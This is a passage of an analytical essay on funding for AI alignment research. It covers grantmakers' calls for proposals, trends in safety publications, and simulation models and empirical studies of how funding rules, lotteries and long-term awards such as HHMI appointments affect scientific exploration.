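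Open Philanthropy said that its listed areas were biased towards those its evaluators knew, and that they were not meant to be the most important ones. It also wrote that perhaps none of the approaches under discussion would be enough to align superintelligent systems. Despite that doubt, there is a case for holding alternatives to a high bar, because bad moonshot proposals are easy to write and slow to assess, and a funder with few evaluators could spend months on them. The drawback is that an unusual proposal must persuade evaluators who are less familiar with its area.

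Other parts of the call encouraged variety. Researchers looking for the concepts a model represents internally had converged on one tool, the sparse autoencoder, and Open Philanthropy asked for work that went beyond it. One of the starred areas, estimating the probability of behaviour too rare to turn up in tests, was fairly theoretical.

Coefficient Giving's newer calls restrict topics less and applicants more. Its *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders of AI safety initiatives, lists ideas they could pursue. The funder's *Build something important* says that a grantmaker who wants to fund a solution has endorsed each idea, but that the list is far from complete, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* invites founders with a better idea to pitch it. The smallest awards, of $200,000 to $2 million over 9 to 18 months, pay a founder to develop and test an approach. Founders who make progress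 can apply for up to $20 million without waiting for the first grant to end. This is a reasonable way to explore, but it favours people who move quickly and want to run an organisation. A mathematician who wants to work quietly with two colleagues for three years would fit it poorly.

Coefficient Giving also looks for projects outside its calls for proposals. It recently approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, start an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. In its early years, Coefficient Giving was less sure what to ask for and gave grantees a lot of freedom to explore. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS, one of the field's main training programmes.

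The UK's Alignment Project tried to widen the field by calling for proposals in research areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The winners that the AI Security Institute gives as examples would be hard to place in most lists of alignment approaches. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training algorithm whose results follow a known probability distribution, which they hope will make it easier to predict what a model will learn. *MSE faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's department of management science and engineering, describes another project, in which Benjamin Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous, misaligned system.

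This variety will last only if the funding continues. The AI Security Institute first promised another round of *The Alignment Project* in the summer of 2026, but later said that a similar programme is unlikely this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

None of this shows how much funding calls change what researchers do. Some funded researchers would have done the same work anyway, and some rejected applicants probably went ahead without a grant. The calls also cannot explain much of the shift in conference papers. Red-teaming and alignment training had already grown rapidly by the time Open Philanthropy's 2025 call closed in April, and many conference authors work for companies or universities that do not depend on AI safety funders. The arrival of chat models is a simpler explanation for the shift.

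### Narrowing in AI research as a whole

Alignment researchers share conferences, tools and models with the rest of AI research, so if the wider field narrows, it could affect them whatever their funders do. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger et al., 2020) measured how widely AI preprints were spread across topics. Variety grew as deep learning emerged and researchers applied it in new settings, then levelled off and perhaps began to fall. Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities and public bodies did, and focused on language, computer vision and information retrieval.

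Companies also had influence beyond their own papers. Their research drew more citations than other work, even after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic, and they collaborated actively with the most prestigious universities. Academics might therefore move towards company topics without taking company money. But citations and joint papers are only indirect evidence of this. Companies may attract citations because they have better computers or researchers, and a prestigious laboratory may have chosen its topic before it began working with a company.

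The narrowing that the study described six years ago was largely a move to deep learning, which later produced the language models that most alignment researchers now study. If funders had spread their money evenly over all the older methods in 2020, much of it would have gone to techniques that fell behind. But deep learning was itself a minority interest for many years, and it survived because a few researchers and funders stayed with it.

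AI tools may also narrow the range of research. Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *Nature* that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not, while the range of topics studied shrinks by about 5 percent, probably because AI helps most where data is already plentiful. A similar effect is plausible in alignment, because its researchers use AI tools heavily and experiments on existing models are easier to automate than the search for a new theory. However, the effect would be small compared with the changes in alignment research since 2020.

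### Whether a falling share is a problem

A field should abandon approaches that fail, which will reduce their share of research. Researchers and funders have responded to results in this way in interpretability, for example. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy noted that interpretability had found limited real-world use and had seldom beaten methods that ignore a model's internals. It therefore starred practical applications, but not the search for better descriptions of what a model represents.

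An approach's share of safety research can also fall because the approach succeeded. Training on human feedback began as alignment research and is now a standard step in building commercial language models. Preprints about it and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, but many of their authors no longer think of the subject as safety. A count of only safety papers will therefore miss much of this work and understate the approach's success.

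An approach can lose share without being neglected. Interpretability's share of safety papers fell by more than two-fifths between 2020 and 2025, but the number of interpretability papers rose from 19 to over 400.

Agent foundations fits none of these descriptions well. Its conference papers went from six in 2020 to about eight in 2025, averaging about six a year in between, while the field grew 38-fold. Researchers did not leave in large numbers, at least by this measure, but newcomers to the field went elsewhere. They had good reasons, since advanced AI turned out to come from large neural networks, which the theory of idealised agents does not directly describe, and experiments on those networks give quick results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had led work on agent foundations from the start, shifted from technical research to communications and policy in 2024.

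Still, these are mostly reasons to think that agent foundations is too slow or less useful for current models, and they don't show that it was tested and failed. Its supporters have always been more concerned with systems far more capable than today's. Open Philanthropy also expects many current techniques to stop working for such systems, so it wants more fundamental research.

Agent foundations had eight conference papers in 2025 and would have needed about 226 to keep its 2020 share. There probably weren't enough good ideas for that many, and theory may benefit more from a few dozen able people than from a fixed share of a growing field. But eight papers is very few if the approach has even a modest chance of mattering, and a funder could double the effort for a tiny fraction of the field's current spending.

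## Why a few funders might explore too little

A grantmaker who thinks agent foundations is less likely to succeed than interpretability has a good reason to fund interpretability. But if every grantmaker and researcher reasons this way, almost nobody will work on agent foundations, even when the field would do better with a few people on it. Philosophers of science have studied this problem with mathematical models since 1990. The models are highly simplified and none is about alignment, but they help show which features of a funding system lead to too little exploration, and whether the number of funders is one of them.

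### Dividing researchers between two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which everyone agrees gives an individual the better chance, or they can guess at the structure and build physical models of it. Each chemist sensibly chooses crystallography, so if model-building is the only method that would have worked, the community never finds the structure.

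Kitcher then asked how a ruler who cared only about finding the structure would assign the chemists. If n people use method i, its chance of success is

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

where pᵢ is the method's chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. Early recruits add the most and later ones add less. For simplicity, Kitcher assumed that the two methods never both succeed. With N researchers in total, the community's chance is then p₁(n) + p₂(N − n). It is highest when one more person would add the same amount to either method, which happens at

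n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Some researchers should therefore use the weaker method whenever

ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

Suppose there are twenty researchers, k is 0.1, and the methods' chances with unlimited staff are 60 and 30 percent. Kitcher's formula gives these results:

| On the better method | On the weaker method | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 52% |
| 18 | 2 | 56% |
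| 13 | 7 | 59% |
| 10 | 10 | 57% |
| 0 | 20 | 26% |

If all twenty people work on the better method, the last of them adds less than one percentage point, while the first person on the weaker method would add almost three.

Concentration is still right in some cases. With these numbers, a community of seven or fewer should put everyone on the better method. Even with twenty people, nobody should use the weaker method if its chance of success with unlimited staff is below about 9 percent. A focus that suits a small field can therefore become a mistake as the field grows, and AI safety has grown fast.

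Ambition can lead chemists to divide themselves between the methods partly as the ruler would. Kitcher supposed that the chemists want a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Some then leave the crowded method for the one with fewer competitors. In the example, eighteen chemists stay with the crowded method and two use the other, which achieves about half of the possible gain.

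Ambition may not spread researchers across methods when a method needs a critical mass. In another version of the model, returns start slowly, speed up and then level off. If eight people are enough to give a method its full chance of success, one person working alone gives it only 4 percent of that chance. Twenty researchers could staff both methods fully and succeed 90 percent of the time, but they may all stay on the better one and succeed 60 percent of the time. Anyone who switched alone would cut their own chance of the prize from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, while three people who switched together would each have slightly more than 3 percent. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who can move a whole group to a new method. A funder who pays for a team can do the same, but scattered grants to individuals might never give an approach enough researchers for a fair test.

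This model gives no reason to prefer many funders. A single funder who could see the whole field could choose the split of thirteen and seven, while five funders who each ranked projects by their individual chances of success would all back the better method. The mistake is judging a project by itself instead of by what it adds to work already under way.

Kitcher's ruler also knows the odds and how adding people affects each method, which no real funder does. Muldoon and Weisberg's research summary, also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes the model's behaviour qualitatively. The exact splits therefore deserve little trust. The advice to compare marginal gains is safer because it assumes only diminishing returns.

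### Searching an unknown landscape

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, dropped the assumption that scientists know the odds. They represented a research topic as a map of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is an approach, a combination of questions, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory, and similar approaches lie close together. A square's height is the importance of what its approach would reveal. The map has two hills on a flat plain, and scientists learn its shape only by exploring it or seeing what others have found.

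Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. "Controls" ignore everyone else and try to climb. "Followers" prefer squares that others have already visited, and "mavericks" avoid them. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 percent of runs, after 80 steps on average. Ten controls found both in 95 percent of runs but took 6,075 steps on average, and even 200 followers found both in only 12 percent of runs. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of valuable approaches explored from 17 to 28 percent, partly because followers followed the mavericks' trails. Since original work probably costs more, Weisberg and Muldoon recommended a few mavericks among many followers.

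Much of this did not hold up. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found errors in the computer code for two of the three strategies. On flat ground, the controls stood still 98 percent of the time when they should have kept walking. Ten scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill found both peaks in an average of 249 steps, about 24 times faster than the controls. Alexander and colleagues also found cases where a community with a single strategy outperformed a mixed one.

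In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) attributed the success of all-maverick communities in the original model to implausible modelling choices, and built an alternative in which a mixture of explorers and followers helps, though not under all conditions. So a mixture may well be best, but the original simulation is poor evidence for it.

### One funder on the landscape

The scientists in these models choose their own projects. Avin (2017), in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, added a central funder that decides who gets to work at all. The map has many hills, and each square is a project that someone could propose. Every turn stands for a year and has four steps:

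1. Scientists whose grants have ended add the value of their finished project to the field's total, then propose the most valuable project next to it.
2. New candidates appear at random places on the map.
3. The funder chooses among old and new candidates, making as many grants as have just ended. About one candidate in five succeeds.
4. The winners work for two to seven years, and the losers leave the field.

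Avin compared five ways of choosing:

| Rule | Whom the funder chooses |
|---|---|
| Best | Candidates with the most valuable projects, which no real funder could identify |
| Best visible | Candidates with the most valuable projects among those close to earlier work; this stands for peer review |
| Lottery | Candidates drawn at random |
| Old boys | Existing grantees only, for ever |
| Triage | Half by "best visible", half by lottery among projects too unfamiliar for reviewers to judge |

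In Avin's model, once a project is finished, repeating it is worth nothing. In the fuller version, a major discovery also lowers the value of similar projects and creates a new group of valuable projects elsewhere. After fifty simulated years, Avin added up the value of all finished projects and averaged the totals over five runs for each funding rule.

On maps of 100 by 100 squares or larger, the lottery often did better than peer review because reviewers can judge a project only if it lies within two squares of earlier work. Each project makes 21 squares visible, so the fifty scientists who start on a map of 10,000 squares together reveal at most about a tenth of it. Early on, peer review therefore rejects roughly nine in ten newcomers without considering what their projects are worth. The lottery funds some of these newcomers, and a few land on hills that nobody knew about.

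Random choice loses its advantage if the topic is small or if reviewers can judge unfamiliar work well. When Avin let reviewers see further, peer review improved relative to the lottery. Triage still did better than peer review even when reviewers could see four or five squares, because half its money went to the best projects they could see. When the model included all three kinds of change in value, triage and the lottery did about as well on large maps as the funder with perfect knowledge.

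Individual grants varied less in value under peer review, which would appeal to a cautious funder, but this advantage shrank or disappeared once discoveries could change the value of other projects. Peer review also renewed grants more often, so a funder that judged itself by how many grantees earned a second grant might be pleased with peer review even though it found less.

In Avin's model, all scientists are equally able and none is a crank. A funder of alignment research that chose at random from all the proposals it received would therefore probably do worse than the simulated lottery. Real lotteries usually screen proposals first, as New Zealand's Health Research Council does. Avin warns against basing policy directly on a single idealised model.

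### Keeping explorers in the field

The lottery's success in Avin's model also depends on where newcomers start. Sakamoto (2023) pointed out in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?* that newcomers in the model can start anywhere, while most real ones train in existing laboratories and begin close to their supervisors' work. The model's scientists also leave as soon as they lose a grant, so a lottery keeps replacing them with people who have different ideas.

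Sakamoto built a simulation with twenty scientists and a fixed budget. Part of the money goes to the five who achieved most in the previous round. The rest either goes to five lottery winners or is split equally among all twenty, like baseline funding from university block grants. Scientists who do no research for two steps in a row leave. Sakamoto then varied the share of newcomers who arrive from other disciplines and can start anywhere.

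If all newcomers came from outside, the best policy was to award 60 to 80 percent of the money by competition, and it hardly mattered how the rest was distributed. In a closed field, competition alone beat any combination of competition and a lottery, because unlucky scientists left and copies of the survivors took their places. Equal funding did much better there because people in unpopular areas could stay long enough to find something. It remained clearly better than the lottery until about a fifth of newcomers came from outside, after which the lottery was slightly ahead.

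Suppose 40 percent of the money is non-competitive, and a scientist in an unpromising area depends on it entirely. By Sakamoto's formula, that scientist lasts about three steps on average under the lottery and ten under equal funding.

Alignment could resemble either kind of field. Many newcomers go through the same few training programmes, which may give them similar ideas, but the UK's Alignment Project has recruited economists and mathematicians from outside the field. Equal shares are also less practical than the simulation suggests. Sakamoto assumed that research increases in proportion to money, however small the grant, and acknowledges that dividing funds among many people would fail if each share were too small to pay for any work.

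*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulation with a very different design, also found that explorers need lasting support. It used language models to act as researchers, reviewers and funders. After ten simulated years, 41 percent of the researchers who favoured distant topics were still active, compared with about 53 percent of the others. Communities made up mostly of these distant explorers began with the widest spread of topics, but over the whole decade they were less diverse than communities of cautious explorers, who moved to topics near their expertise. This fits the economist Gustavo Manso's theory that people explore more when funders tolerate early failure. But the simulated researchers chose from a fixed list of topics and submitted papers that already existed, so none could have opened up a new field. The simulation could measure how widely research was spread,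 but not whether distant exploration would have been worthwhile.

Fields can also become conservative without pressure from funders. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor simulated laboratories that earn credit and train students, who then found laboratories of their own. Laboratories that did risky work could become more common even when their average reward was lower, because the few that had great success trained a large share of the next generation. That advantage weakened if students could not repeat their supervisor's success. Safe methods are easier to teach, so they can come to dominate a field even if nobody prefers them. More funders would not correct this unless some deliberately supported work that had no established school.

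### Several funders judging alone

Avin and Sakamoto each simulated a single funder, so their results do not show what a second or third would add. A simple calculation does. If each of m funders would back a project with probability p, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one backs it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Take a good but unusual project that each funder would back with probability 0.3, and a worthless one that each would back by mistake with probability 0.1:

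| Independent funders | Good project gets money | Worthless project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 51% | 19% |
| 3 | 66% | 27% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% |

Having several funders improves a good project's chance of funding only if they sometimes disagree. If five funders think alike, the chance stays near 30 percent, however many of them the author applies to. Suppose the five make a shared decision half the time, perhaps because they all take Coefficient Giving's advice, and judge independently the other half. The chance is then 57 percent, between the figures for two and three independent funders.

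Having more funders also means more bad grants. Suppose ten of a hundred unusual proposals are good and the rest are worthless. On average, one funder would back three good ones and nine worthless ones, while five independent funders would together back about eight good ones and 37 worthless ones. Each extra good project therefore comes with about five extra failures. If all the grants cost the same, the additional spending makes sense only if a good project achieves more than about six grants' worth of ordinary research. That is believable in a field that hopes for a few very large successes, but it is an assumption that the calculation does not support.

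Harmful projects are a more serious problem than worthless ones, which only waste their grants. A project that gives dangerous abilities to people who would misuse them can hurt everyone, and it can go ahead even if only one funder approves it. If each funder has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving such a project, the chance that at least one of five independent funders approves it is 41 percent.

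Requiring agreement instead lowers every project's chance of being funded. If two people at a foundation must both approve a grant and they judge independently, the harmful project's chance falls to 1 percent, but the good unusual project's chance also falls, to 9 percent. Joint approval therefore suits research that could do damage, while one approval is enough for research that can only waste money, and a single foundation could use both rules. If each of five staff members could approve harmless projects alone, and they really judged independently, the good unusual project would have the same 83 percent chance as it would with five separate funders.

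### When early results spread too fast

Funders and researchers who start with different views may lose those differences as they learn from one another. Kevin Zollman studied this by simulating scientists who choose between theories, and *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2021) reviews his work and later studies. Each simulated scientist tests whichever theory currently looks best, shares the results with certain colleagues, and updates on the results those colleagues share. In a closely connected community, a run of misleading results can persuade everyone to drop the better theory, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections reach the right answer more often because some group is likely to keep testing the unpopular theory. Philosophers call this period of disagreement "transient diversity"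 because it should end once the evidence is good enough.

Zollman uses stomach ulcers as a historical example. An influential study in 1954 convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so they settled on acid as the cause of ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall's work overturned that conclusion in the early 1980s. If fewer people had known about the 1954 study, someone might have kept looking for bacteria.

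Suppose a new method works in 60 percent of trials and the old one in 50 percent. A laboratory that tries the new method three times and gives up if it fails at least twice will abandon it 35 percent of the time. If the whole field trusts that one laboratory, the field will abandon the better method just as often. If five laboratories each run three trials before hearing from the others, all five will give up only about 0.5 percent of the time. Sharing all fifteen results after the trials would help everyone, but sharing a verdict before enough people have tested the method can lead the whole field to abandon it.

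The same could happen among grantmakers. If the largest funder turns down a new approach and other funders hear about it before assessing the approach themselves, they may all reject it because of one early judgement. They could easily avoid this by recording their own assessments before discussing them.

Limiting communication between scientists would be a much worse remedy. Wu and O'Connor report that Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues found it helped only when the problem was difficult, and even then it slowed progress greatly. Alignment is probably difficult enough for it to help, but researchers who hid results would also repeat one another's failures. Stubbornness can also preserve diversity, because a stubborn scientist keeps testing an unpopular theory, but too much stubbornness divides a community into camps that never agree.

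Wu and O'Connor suggest that funding bodies could give most of their money to the most promising theories and regularly set aside smaller sums for less promising ones. This is easier with one or a few large funders than with many small ones, which may each leave the unpopular work to others. Too little exploration is therefore easier to fix in a field with concentrated funding, provided the main funder wants to fix it.

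### What holds when the assumptions change

Avin and Sakamoto both found that combining competitive funding with another kind usually works better than either alone, but they disagree about which kind to add. The case for a lottery is fragile because it depends on a steady supply of newcomers with different ideas. Equal funding did as well or nearly as well across most of the conditions Sakamoto tried, including different numbers and widths of hills.

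In all those conditions, good projects tended to lie near other good projects. Alexander and colleagues also tried more rugged landscapes, where a small change in approach can turn a valuable project into a useless one. On these landscapes, learning from others helped only in particular circumstances, and they concluded that the value of dividing labour may depend on features of the landscape that nobody can know. Sakamoto replies that important discoveries usually lead to a series of related papers, which would be unlikely on a very rugged landscape. This reply is plausible for most sciences, but less certain for the alignment of systems much more capable than today's, where a method that works now may stop working after a modest change in the system.

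The right amount of exploration also depends on the time horizon. In Sakamoto's closed field with equal funding, the best share for competition was 60 to 80 percent in the short run but 20 to 40 percent in the long run, so a field that expects to have little time should explore less. Bedessem (2019) doubts more generally that current models of divided labour, which leave out important aspects of research, can identify good ways to govern it. A grantmaker can't use them to decide what percentage to spend on untried approaches.

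None of these simulations varied the number of funders either. The argument that a few funders will explore too little therefore depends mainly on whether additional funders would disagree with the existing ones, and about what. One large funder that set aside money for projects its reviewers could not judge might explore more than ten funders who shared its taste would.

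## Long-term awards to people

Even when a funder backs an untried approach, a short deadline can discourage exploration. A scientist who must show results within three years to keep a laboratory open has good reason to work on whatever is most likely to succeed. Long-term awards are meant to remove that pressure by funding a person for five years or more, letting them change direction, and allowing for early failure.

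### How to reward exploration

The theory behind these awards comes from Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*. In his model, a worker has two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. A conventional method has a known chance of success, p. A new method looks worse at first, with an estimated chance m, but one success would raise the estimate to q, which is higher than p. The worker explores by trying the new method first, keeping it if it succeeds and going back to the conventional method if it fails. Exploring gives more expected successes than using the conventional method twice if

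m + mq + (1 − m)p > 2p

If the conventional method works half the time and q is 70 percent, the new method is worth trying when m is above about 42 percent. Over ten periods, an m of 18 percent is enough, because the worker has longer to use a good discovery.

The difficulty starts when someone else pays the worker and can see only the results. A bonus for early success encourages the worker to use the conventional method, which is more likely to succeed at first. The best contract for exploration therefore pays nothing for an early success alone. It pays for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure, so a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may reward early failure, because failure is then a sign that the worker tried it.

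Motivating exploration also requires the payer to commit to the contract in advance, because a series of short contracts always works less well and sometimes doesn't work at all. The worker also needs prompt feedback to know whether to continue with the new method or drop it.

In the model, the threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also makes the conventional method more attractive. Whether a funder should promise to keep supporting people who fail depends on which is the greater danger, idleness or conventional work. The model does not justify making that promise without a later reward.

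Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory experiment, *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, in which people ran a simulated lemonade stand. One group earned a fixed wage, another a share of all profits, and a third a share of profits from the second half only. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80 percent of the third group ended with the best location, compared with 60 percent on the fixed wage and 40 percent on the ordinary profit share. Removing the penalty for early failure and adding a later reward both seem to have helped. But a business game involves much less risk than a scientific career.

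### Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence from real science comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009). The paper begins with Mario Capecchi, who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1980 with three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi spent almost all his effort on the third project anyway, had strong evidence within four years that it worked, and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. He took this risk on an ordinary NIH grant, so the standard system did not prevent it. But he later wrote that failure would have ended his funding, and nobody knows how many other scientists followed their reviewers' advice.

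Azoulay and colleagues compared the NIH's standard project grant, the R01, with appointments as an investigator of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder of biomedical research. The two differed in several ways at once:

| | NIH project grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Typically three to five years | Usually five years, with at least one renewal |
| What it funds | A specific project | A person, who may change direction |
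| First review | As strict as later ones | Fairly lenient |
| After a failed renewal | Funding stops | Two years of funding to wind down |
| Feedback | Some, at renewal | Detailed, from leading scientists |

HHMI's practice matched its stated policy. It ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review and 28.3 percent of the remaining ones at the second. Scientists who had published more were more likely to pass the second review, but not the first. This is close to what Manso recommends on theoretical grounds, which is to tolerate early failure and reward later success.

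The study followed 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The controls were 393 scientists in similar fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly depended on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from characteristics such as gender, type of laboratory, NIH funding and number of highly cited papers. They dropped four investigators whose records were too strong for any control to match, and 45 controls who had very little chance of appointment. They gave more weight to the remaining 348 controls who most resembled the remaining 69 investigators, then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

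| Papers | Estimated effect of appointment | 95 percent range | Estimate without weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +39% | 13% to 73% | +19% |
| Top 25% by citations | +31% | 5% to 63% | +24% |
| Top 5% | +55% | 13% to 113% | +34% |
| Top 1% | +96% | 23% to 215% | +44% |

The ranges, calculated here from the published standard errors, are wide because the study has few investigators and top papers are rare. The data are consistent with a 30 percent increase in the number of papers in the top 1 percent, but also with a tripling.

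Investigators also had more failures than the controls. They published 35 percent more papers that, adjusted for age, drew fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier paper. Their work also became more varied. Only 8.5 percent of the keywords on their later papers had appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4 percent for the controls, and a wider range of journals cited the later papers. Their keywords were also about 2.7 percent newer, a difference of roughly seven months, since the average keyword was about 23 years old.

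The two groups' output diverged only four or five years after appointment. For the first three years, they published at about the same rate, and the controls may have been slightly ahead on highly cited papers. A funder judging the programme after three years would have seen no benefit.

### Whether the award made the difference

José Luis Ricón re-examined the published figures on his blog, Nintil, and doubted that the award had caused the whole effect. Before their appointment, the investigators already averaged 2.28 times as many top-1-percent papers as the controls. By the end of the study the ratio was 2.65, only 16 percent higher, but that figure includes papers from before the award. Without those papers, the investigators averaged about 12.5 top papers and the controls 4.2, a ratio of almost three, which is 30 percent higher than before the award. On these simple averages, most of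 the investigators' advantage existed before HHMI appointed them, but it grew afterward.

The weighting that raises the estimate from 44 to 96 percent is meant to correct for that early lead. Ricón compares scientists to fund managers to explain why it might overcorrect. Some managers with excellent five-year records are skilled and others were lucky, and the lucky ones will probably do worse in the next five years. Giving extra weight to controls with many early successes may likewise favour scientists who were lucky, and their later decline would make HHMI's effect look larger than it was. The weighted controls' output of highly cited papers did decline.

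HHMI's judges also had information that was missing from the statistical model, because they studied each finalist's plans in depth. The model used only a few facts about each scientist and predicted the judges' choices poorly, with a fit of 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the judges could recognise scientists who were about to do something original, those scientists might have done it without HHMI. Azoulay and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. They point out that the two groups were similar beforehand in the novelty of their topics and the range of journals that cited them, and that similar panels had chosen the controls. This makes the explanation less likely, but a scientist's plans may not show in earlier papers.

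Azoulay and colleagues' main evidence that the funder did more than pick better scientists is that its investigators also published more failures, which better selection alone should not produce. But the investigators published more papers of every kind, so some increase in failures was to be expected. In the version that compares weighted groups after appointment, total papers rose by 26 percent and failures by 31 percent. The share of papers that failed therefore rose only slightly, while the share in the top 1 percent rose by about half. This is good evidence that the investigators had more success but weak evidence that they took more risk, although the worst failures may never have led to a paper and so would not be counted.

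Other explanations have less support. If HHMI's prestige attracted citations by itself, an appointment should also have increased citations to papers the scientist had already written. Azoulay and two other colleagues looked for this in a separate study and found only a very small effect. Adventurous scientists also could not select themselves by applying, because universities nominated the candidates. Ricón replies that universities knew what HHMI wanted, and that scientists now put themselves forward. Some of the effect may come from prestige drawing talented young people to HHMI laboratories, since the 73 investigators trained 83 future prize winners, while the 393 controls trained 90.

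Azoulay and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the award's terms from the effect of its money, and HHMI investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. The comparison is also dated. Ricón found that fewer than a tenth of R01 grants now last three years or less, and HHMI has lengthened its terms to seven years. The study is still good evidence that a generous award with these terms can help exceptional scientists, but its 96 percent estimate is a poor guide to how much another funder would gain by copying the award.

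### Later programmes

The NIH has a similar award, the Director's Pioneer Award, which gives scientists about $700,000 a year for five years to pursue a broad programme of research. An evaluation that Ricón describes compared 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 with finalists, HHMI investigators and ordinary NIH grantees. Ninety-four experts also rated 1,923 papers for impact and innovation. The winners did about as well as the HHMI investigators, though the experts rated the investigators slightly higher. Both groups did better than the finalists, who did better than similar NIH grantees.

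The finalists are a better comparison than HHMI's controls, since they had applied for the same award and come close to winning it. But their citation records were slightly weaker beforehand, and the judges presumably had a reason for turning them down. About 80 percent of unsuccessful applicants still pursued their proposed work at least partly, and 24 percent pursued all of it, so counting the winners' projects overstates how much new research the award made possible.

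If the money for Pioneer awards had gone to randomly chosen R01 grants, it would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more citations in total. But the Pioneer winners' best papers drew more citations than the best papers from those grants. Whether the awards are good value depends on how much more a breakthrough is worth than ordinary good work.

European evidence is less encouraging. The European Research Council (ERC) began in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research, and offers five-year grants averaging about €2 million for projects that scientists propose themselves. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, studied the ERC's first seven years, when it funded 4,400 of about 43,000 applications. They used novelty as a stand-in for risk, and compared winners with unsuccessful applicants before and after the decision.

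Established scientists did not do significantly more novel work after winning. Early-career winners did, but only compared with applicants who lost in the second stage, and partly because those applicants became more cautious. Veugelers and colleagues suggest that the losing applicants had learned that funders do not reward risk. If so, a competition meant to fund adventurous research could make some applicants more cautious.

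Veugelers and colleagues replaced "risky" with "novel" in the title when they published the study in a journal as *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025). The change is sensible, since a project can be new without being likely to fail. The ERC result also does not directly contradict the HHMI one, because ERC grants may have led to more ambitious work that the measure of novelty missed.

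The largest change has come at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the NIH. Its *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) (R35)* generally lasts five years, while most of the institute's R01 grants lasted four. The award is meant to give scientists more stability and flexibility. Genes to Genomes' *Mixed feelings about MIRA* explains that one award covers all the research the institute supports in a laboratory, that applicants do not have to list specific aims, and that reviewers concentrate on the scientist's promise and record.

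By 2025, more than 70 percent of the scientists with R01-type funding from the institute had a MIRA, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biological societies. FASEB also reported an early analysis in which MIRA holders published more, were cited more and applied for fewer grants from other parts of the NIH than similar R01 holders. These results show that funding people can work on a large scale and save time. They are weak evidence of exploration, because a scientist can publish more by continuing with familiar work.

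### Length, freedom and amount

Each of these programmes changed several things together:

| Programme | Length | Freedom | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHMI | Longer | More | More |
| Pioneer Award | About the same as recent R01 grants | More | More |
| ERC | Longer than most grants | Scientists choose their own projects | More |
| MIRA | Slightly longer | More | Less for some |

The effects of a grant's length and size are also hard to separate in data on ordinary grants. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) examined more than 200,000 grants to American universities and found that each extra year came with about $500,000 more on average. Hardly any small grants lasted longer than six years.

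In an experiment, Myers and Tham asked 4,175 American professors to imagine receiving a grant they could spend on any research. The grant was worth between $100,000 and $2 million and lasted two to ten years, with both the amount and the length chosen at random. The professors picked the two most important changes it would allow them to make from a list of five, which included taking more risk, working faster and moving in new directions.

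Grant length had little effect on risk overall. Doubling it raised the share of professors who chose riskier projects by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. It lowered the share who chose to work faster by about four points. Longer grants did encourage risk among professors with tenure. The effect of doubling the length was about seven points greater for them than for professors without tenure. A longer grant may not help a junior scientist whose university will decide on tenure before the grant ends.

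These are answers to a hypothetical question, and only about 3 percent of the professors Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey, though those who did were similar to the others in funding and publications. The experiment is still the clearest evidence on the effect of award length alone, and it gives little support to the idea that a few more years will make most scientists bolder. It also conflicts with the ERC study, which found some benefit among early-career scientists and none among established ones. This may be because a real ERC grant, unlike a hypothetical one, improves a young scientist's chance of getting a permanent job.

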